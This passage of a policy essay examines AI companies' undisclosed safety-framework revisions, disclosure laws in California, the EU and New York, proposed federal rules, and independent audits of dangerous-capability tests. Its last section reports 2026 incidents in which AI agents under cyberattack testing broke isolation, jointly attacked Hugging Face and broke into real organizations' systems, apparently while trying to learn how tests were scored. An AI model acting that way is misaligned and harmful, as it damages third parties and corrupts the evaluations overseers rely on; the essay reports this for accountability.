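Companies announced some of these revisions at length, but many smaller changes are hard to find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies change their commitments without telling readers. It collected every retrievable public version of twelve companies' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or blog post. It then followed 710 individual commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

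Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Under his strict measure, a vague mention counts as silence, but under the lenient one, the company is silent only if its account doesn't point to the change at all.

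Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient measure. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, so they have no rate of silent changes.

Of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Counting the 173 newly added commitments as changes lowers that share to about 48%. Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the difference ran the same way in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, at least seven of the eight would lean that way by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

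One change concerns Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research. The old version referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and drops the twofold example. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but removing the number and date range makes this threshold less precise and makes it harder for an outsider to argue that a model has crossed it.

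Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, and Zhu found no other company that does this. But it didn't publish one for its largest revision, in which it also dropped the unilateral pause. Of that revision's 86 material changes, 58 were silent under the strict measure and 27 under the lenient one.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and the only other coders were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. Two of them recoded a sample and often disagreed with him about whether an account had described a change fully or only vaguely. They agreed with him 94% of the time about whether it had pointed to the change at all, so the lenient figure of 30% is more reliable. Both rates also fell, to 49% and 20%, when he counted whole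 sections instead of single commitments.

Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid changes on purpose. The person writing a changelog may simply remember the new policies better than the deleted clauses. Either way, readers can't hold a company to a commitment if they don't know that it has changed.

### Objections to the argument

An executive can expect transformative AI within five years and still think that today's model is harmless. That would excuse a company from adopting expensive protections now, but it is a poor reason not to test. Companies need tests to find out when a model stops being harmless, and those that expect transformative AI soon have little time to develop them. Even if a company thought there was only a one-in-five chance that systems capable of causing a catastrophe would arrive within a few years, a few weeks of testing would be a small burden compared with the possible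 harm.

Mistral is less open to the charge of inconsistency because it doesn't make the same claims about transformative AI. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Mistral's leadership for consistently playing down the risks of advanced AI. Whether or not Mistral is right about those risks, publishing no tests for them is consistent with its position. The charge is also hard to support against DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, since panellists found little sign that they engage with existential risk at all.

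A simpler criticism of these four companies doesn't depend on what their leaders believe. They release capable models that might already help someone cause serious harm, and the public has no results to judge by. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which let businesses add the safety controls they need and let independent researchers examine the model. But knowing what Mistral found in its own tests would also help businesses choose suitable controls.

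Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the boldest claims about automated AI research and also publish some of the fullest results on it, which is evidence against the idea that bold claims go with thin reporting. Perhaps companies that expect transformative AI soon take testing more seriously, or perhaps the richest companies can afford both the research and the reports. Nine companies are too few to determine which explanation is right.

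Of the nine companies, xAI fits the argument about reporting best. Elon Musk, who runs it, takes the danger seriously enough to have supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Yet xAI published no results on automated AI research for Grok 4.1, and panellists noted the gap between what Musk says and what his company does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much better on reporting, but not on planning. They are building towards systems they describe as dangerous, and the best grade any of them has for preparing to control those systems is a D+.

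## Laws that require companies to publish test results

In 2024, no law required AI companies to publish anything about their dangerous-capability tests, though some had promised to. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their results, and the European Union's AI Act requires tests and a detailed report to a regulator. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

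| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, in most cases | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | Over $500 million | No minimum | Over $500 million |
| Tests | Those in the company's own framework | State-of-the-art tests for four named risks | Mostly as in California |
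| For the public | Summary of risk assessments and results | Summary, but only where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Mostly as in California |
| For the authority only | Summary of risks from internal use | Full framework and full report on each model | Mostly as in California |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

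### California's SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then set up a group of experts to propose a policy for the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the group's report.

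The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model that the company built on. A company that has trained such a model must publish some basic facts when it releases one, such as the intended uses and supported languages. Only a company whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk.

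SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

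This list leaves out some things that companies already test. The cyberattack clause covers a model that acts on its own, so it doesn't seem to cover one that helps a human hacker who stays in charge. Automated AI research isn't on the list either, although a company might assess it as a step towards losing control of a model.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the assessments it made under that framework, their results, and how much outside testers were involved. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

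The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how much elicitation is enough, or what a summary must contain. A company could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model's biology capabilities and that the model didn't reach the company's threshold, without giving the number of questions, a human baseline or a margin of error. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law only encourages companies to follow the industry's best practices.

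According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it relies on disclosure instead of prescribing technical requirements. If a legislature had written a list of biology benchmarks into law in 2025, some of the required benchmarks might already be saturated by the best models.

SB 53 is stricter about timing. xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks after the release, which would now be a violation by a company the law covers. Google's explanation for the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the first version was experimental, might still be a partial defense, because the law doesn't count sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it as a release. A company could try to stretch that exception to a public "experimental" version, though the argument would be hard to make if millions of people were using the model for ordinary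 work.

Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, their own cybersecurity or national security if published. As far as they safely can, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years. Readers can't check the redactions, but an investigator could ask for the original.

The public gets much less information about the risks of companies' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish an annual report, but only on safety incidents, so the public may never learn what the summaries contain.

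The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter companies from claiming to have run tests they never ran. The ban does little about the weak arguments that Stein-Perlman criticized in 2025, because a company can sincerely and reasonably believe a conclusion that its tests don't support very well.

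The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the leading companies, it is a much smaller share.

A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, at least until the company changes them. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. But it can still weaken a promise, and the law doesn't require it to list every edit, so many of the unannounced changes that Zhu found could continue.

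### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model using standardized protocols, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't itself require the provider to publish the results.

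A voluntary Code of Practice describes the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

SB 53 lets each company choose its tests, but the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU, even though its own framework left that risk out as of December 2025. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art tests that elicit at least as much capability from a model as a likely misuser could.

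Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and completes a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market. It sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) within five business days of confirming it.

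The company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, and give its reasons and uncertainties. A company that tells investors transformative AI is two years away would have trouble giving the AI Office a much later date without explaining the difference.

For each model, the company sends the AI Office a report on its risk assessment. Under the Code, the report covers how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the scores compare with human baselines where there are any, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These include many of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards in 2025. The AI Office may therefore have much better accounts of the tests than anyone else.

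The public gets at most a summary, which should describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level and can leave out commercially sensitive details. A signatory has to publish these shortened versions of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could argue that it doesn't need to publish anything. That argument would be weak if outsiders might help find the model's risks.

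The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai weren't on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, but Meta still has to comply with the Act.

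Whether a company signed doesn't reliably predict what it publishes. Meta didn't sign but published results and a conclusion about risk for Muse Spark, while Mistral signed but published neither for Mistral Large 3.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable for older models only in 2027.

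### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". After pressure from the industry, the version she approved in December required less of developers, Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

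The RAISE Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That should include any popular chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new state office with the power to make rules. For readers of system cards, this may be the most important difference between New York's law and California's SB 53. The office might be able to use regulation to require details such as human baselines or the number of test questions, if its powers allow, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

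### What a silent company would have to publish

Suppose a company has revenues of $1 billion and releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, without a word about dangerous capabilities.

California requires AI companies covered by its law to publish a framework covering weapons, autonomous cyberattack and loss of control. By the day they release a model, they must also publish a summary of what they found when they applied the framework to it. Both documents can be short. New York will require much the same from January 2027. In the EU, companies must run the tests and be able to prove to the AI Office that they did, but they might not have to publish any results unless they have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

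The three laws would therefore require a company of this size to publish something about its tests, but not a system card as detailed as OpenAI's for GPT-5.5.

California's law may not apply at all to many of the companies that publish nothing today. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those. It leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning.

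Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters per token. To reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Mistral would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens, many times what developers usually report, so the law almost certainly doesn't cover Mistral unless the company has trained a much larger model. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 41 trillion tokens, which is high but possible.

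DeepSeek disclosed that V3, its main model at the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V4 would have needed about three times as many to cross the EU's threshold and about 30 times as many to cross California's, so it could easily be above the first and below the second.

Alibaba Group's revenue is far above $500 million, so only the computing threshold could exempt it. Alibaba Cloud doesn't release the weights of its flagship model, Qwen 3.5 Max, which makes the model's size and training harder to estimate.

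None of the three laws exempts a company because of where it is based. SB 53's definitions don't mention a developer's location, and the AI Act applies to any model on the EU market. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk also apply when the weights are released openly. But California's Attorney General might find it hard to collect a fine from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have their headquarters in Hangzhou, China.

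California's computing threshold can miss a capable model that a company trained efficiently, while the EU's may soon cover too many models. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. SB 53 requires a California state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

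### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, only four months had passed since the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies. It can begin by asking a company for documents without announcing the request, so a lack of news is weak evidence of what the AI Office is doing.

Staffing may limit enforcement. In July 2025, the chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading experts even though it had no regulation to enforce.

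California was also slow to start. In early 2026, its Office of Emergency Services hadn't yet released the official reporting system and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

The best-known accusation that a company had breached SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cyberattack capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

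OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined "High" cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute is about how to read a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance, not the compliance itself, so a sincere misreading wouldn't necessarily excuse a breach. But the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading is right. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a clear promise.

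SB 53 may still have affected what companies publish. Among the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the clearest improvements in 2026 were Meta's report on Muse Spark and xAI's fuller card for Grok 4.6. SB 53 almost certainly covers both of these American companies, and both published the documents after it took effect. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had still published no conclusions about risk as of June, and the law may not cover some or all of them.

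That pattern is weak evidence that the law worked. Meta and xAI also had duties under the AI Act, and Meta had a new flagship model to introduce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were publishing results before any law required it.

### Federal pre-emption and proposals for a national law

Congress could pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, the state laws. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

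An early attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need a court or Congress to agree with them.

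Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and also tell the states to do nothing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September 2026, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally binding.

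Some of the companies have nevertheless asked for binding rules. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic published a detailed framework for a federal law in June, after backing SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would require them to publish system cards for high-risk models and a risk report at least every six months.

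The proposal uses the EU's computing threshold, which is lower than SB 53's, so it would cover efficient models that SB 53 misses. Its spending test would also cover companies that invest heavily before they earn much. Smaller developers, perhaps including Mistral and DeepSeek, could still fall below both financial thresholds.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), gives the details.

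Two of these principles would directly change what is known about dangerous capabilities. One would require companies to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. The other would require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, so the evidence would no longer come only from the developer and the testers it invites. The government could block the training or use of a model if its protections were inadequate for its capabilities.

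Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days voluntarily. That may be as long as a company thinks it can wait when its competitors don't wait at all, which is an argument for a law that binds them all.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that met every requirement would still be liable for harm under ordinary civil law. Both provisions would make his proposal less appealing to companies that want a national law mainly to override state laws.

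Writing in a conservative magazine, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Other critics think the proposal is too weak, including some AI safety experts who said it wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

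### Arguments against mandatory disclosure

Some companies object that disclosure laws force them to give away trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI argued that the law exposes proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. The objection is much weaker against SB 53. A score on a biology test reveals little about how a company built its model, and SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and lets companies redact trade secrets.

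Cost is a stronger argument against the EU's rules than against California's. Publishing a summary costs little for a company that has already run the tests, and California's revenue threshold exempts small developers. The EU's requirements are more expensive because they call for state-of-the-art tests and a long report for each model. The expense could delay a smaller provider's release, though a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations can probably afford the tests too. Differences between jurisdictions add to the cost, but New York removed many of them when it copied California.

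Disclosure laws might also reassure people without making them safer. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, feared that the EU Code's transparency rules could create "a false sense of security". SB 53 is open to the same criticism, since a reader could take a published summary as proof that the state has checked the tests. The state hasn't checked them, and the law doesn't require it to. A clearer statement in each report that no authority had reviewed the results would help, and so would independent review.

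Perhaps the most worrying objection to these laws is that disclosure can put the companies that test the most at a disadvantage. A company that runs twenty tests under a demanding framework has more results to explain and more commitments it could break than one that runs two tests under a vague framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

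The EU's approach handles this better. If every company has to test for the same four risks, none can reduce its exposure by leaving one out. But somebody has to keep the requirements current. The chairs suggested reviewing them about every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. By comparison, OpenAI released its first "High" model for cyberattack in February 2026 and its first "Critical" one seven months later, in September.

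## Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Outside testers produce new results, but an independent audit would check whether the company ran its own tests properly and reported them accurately. The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### How an audit of test results would work

Suppose a company reports a score of 50% on a biology test with 156 questions, the size of OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. The auditor first asks for every question, answer and grade, and a log of every time the company ran the test. The auditor can use the log to check whether the company left out any runs. A company might prefer to publish its lowest score on a dangerous-capability test, whereas on most AI tests it is tempted to publish its highest.

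The auditor then checks that the company tested the model it released. One way is to compare the tested and released weights using digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. The auditor also needs to compare the system prompts and safety filters, because these affect the model's answers too. An auditor could find out, for example, whether Google DeepMind's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were "very minor".

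Next, the auditor reruns part of the test and regrades a random sample of the original answers. If the company had misgraded 16 of the 156 answers, an auditor who regraded 30 of them would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it had misgraded only three, the chance would be about 48%, but three mistakes would change the score by less than two percentage points. Rerunning the test is harder if the company has replaced the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to the same version after an update, so that they can repeat the tests and the company can't pick which runs to report.

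The auditor compares all this with the claims in the system card, including the human baseline, the number of attempts and the conclusion about risk. OpenAI's two versions of the GPT-5.5 card describe SecureBio's findings differently, and an auditor could ask SecureBio which description is right.

Finally, the auditor issues an opinion. Financial auditors have four main options: the accounts are fair, they are fair apart from a specific problem, they are not fair, or there wasn't enough evidence to tell. An AI auditor would need the last option whenever a company withheld data as too dangerous to share.

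This procedure would catch wrong scores, missing runs, a switched model and conclusions that contradict the data, but not a bad test that the company reported honestly. For example, better elicitation raised the score on some of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. An auditor who reran those tests with Meta's own tools would probably have got about 5% and confirmed Meta's report.

An auditor could also judge whether the tests were good enough to support the company's conclusion. That would be much more useful to the public, but experts disagree about how hard a test has to be, so two competent auditors might reach opposite opinions on the same evidence.

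### The audit rules made in 2026

Illinois passed the first state law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. California passed two laws about the auditors, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Under all three laws and the agreement, the company chooses its own auditor.

| | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the public gets | What follows a failed audit |
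|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company, but pay can't depend on the result | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No penalty for the finding itself, but the state can sue over the breach |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit, with the same rule on pay | The state's criteria for auditors, but not necessarily any audit results | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | The company | A register of auditors, but not their reports | Nothing automatic |
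| White House Accord | The company chooses, and presumably pays | No stated duty to publish | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and has similar rules on safety frameworks and published summaries. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with those rules.

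Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

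The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, explain how the auditor did the work and disclose conflicts of interest. The company then publishes the report with redactions. The state's Attorney General can request a copy, which the company can also redact.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, and the law doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests. But one of the rules it covers bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can hardly check that rule without comparing at least some published results with the underlying data. A company that used weak tests could still get a clean audit, as long as it followed its own framework and described the results truthfully.

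If the auditor finds that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a company that skips the audit. The published report may harm the company more than the fine, since customers and journalists can read that an auditor found a breach.

Neither of California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, requires AI companies to be audited. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the qualifications for auditors, and lets audited companies pay their auditors market rates. Each designated auditor must report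 yearly to the state on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but does not have to report what it found at particular companies.

A company might volunteer for such an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an auditor examined the model under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. However, companies may prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy.

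AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

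Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client, which can keep it private. The report must list anything the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in access. That list would be very informative if the client published it. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but the law sets no penalty for a company that gets a bad report.

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's risk reports

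On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

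Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent "auditor or evaluator" each check that this monitoring works, and both report to a committee of the company's board. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards.

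The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, not what the company published about its tests, so a signatory could pass this audit and still publish a system card with little detail. The words "or evaluator" also allow a company to rely on the outside testers it already works with.

Officials and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. Missing these dates would not break any law, but they fall about a year before Illinois requires any audits.

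Anthropic has committed to outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, but only once a model has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic judged that no model had done so by November, so the requirement may not have applied yet.

Anthropic has also voluntarily invited a review. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR published a review of it. METR broadly agreed that the risk was low but criticized some of the argument and evidence. This is a good precedent because readers could see where the reviewer disagreed. But METR reviewed the company's reasoning about one risk, which is a much smaller job than checking its biology and cyber results.

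### Who could do the audits

The most practical objection is that few organizations could do this work well. Ordinary technology auditors can check records and controls, but they may not be able to judge whether a virology question is good. Specialist testers such as METR and SecureBio have the expertise but few staff, and METR was already too busy to test GPT-5.5 directly.

Rules on independence further shrink the pool of possible auditors. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating an assessment they helped design or run for the client. Several of Meta's outside testers helped it design experiments for Muse Spark, so they couldn't audit those experiments under this rule. The rule is sensible, but it excludes some of the people who understand the tests best.

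Illinois offers a partial solution by letting audit firms contract with AI safety specialists. A firm could handle the records itself and hire a virologist to regrade answers. This should work for checking results, but it won't help much if every firm wants the same few specialists in the same month.

AI safety audits also have no agreed standard. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has nothing as settled as the accounting rules that financial auditors use. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason at a hearing on the bill. A supporter argued at the hearing that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements.

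I think the Chamber is right about the lack of standards but wrong to treat it as a reason to wait. Auditors don't need a new standard for much of the basic work, such as matching model versions and recalculating scores. For the rest, they could start with what exists. STREAM covers the reporting of chemical and biological tests, and Charnock and colleagues mention AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who could find each other's weak spots. The Accord is less reassuring because it leaves the standards to the companies alone.

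The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor depends on its client. The Illinois law and SB 813 forbid a company from paying an auditor more for a good result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors so that careless ones can't underbid careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Both writers work for firms that could gain from such rules, and Desai's firm sells AI audits. But the incentive they describe is real, because a careful audit costs more and is more likely to embarrass the client.

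Registration helps a little, because California will let people report misconduct by an auditor, and AB 1405 bars audit firms from punishing employees who report it. But registration isn't proof of quality, and the state must say on the register that it doesn't endorse anyone listed.

A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so an audit levy wouldn't be a big change. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, which may be difficult for a state emergency management agency.

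### What the 2026 incidents revealed

An audit checks what a company recorded, while incident reports can reveal events the company didn't plan to measure. In 2026, several incident reports concerned the dangerous-capability tests themselves.

The public first learned of an attack on Hugging Face's systems from Hugging Face itself, which disclosed it on 16 July, a few days after it happened. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a cyberattack test, according to its technical report on the incident.

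On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published reports on what had happened. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, which went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, as Mascellino also notes.

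These reports contain information that system cards usually lack. A cyber score measures how often a model succeeds at its assigned tasks, not whether it might attack a target outside the test. The score also usually describes one model working alone, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

The incidents also raise doubts about published scores. A model that can find out how a test is scored may get a high score without having the ability being tested, or a low score despite having it. There is no evidence that this distorted any score in a published card, but an auditor should ask for records of what the model did during the test as well as its final answers.

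Disclosure was slow in Anthropic's case. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 in June, about seven weeks before the public learned that the model had been involved in a breach. The breach may have happened after the card appeared, or Anthropic may not have known about it yet. Either way, people who relied on the card lacked this information until the end of July.

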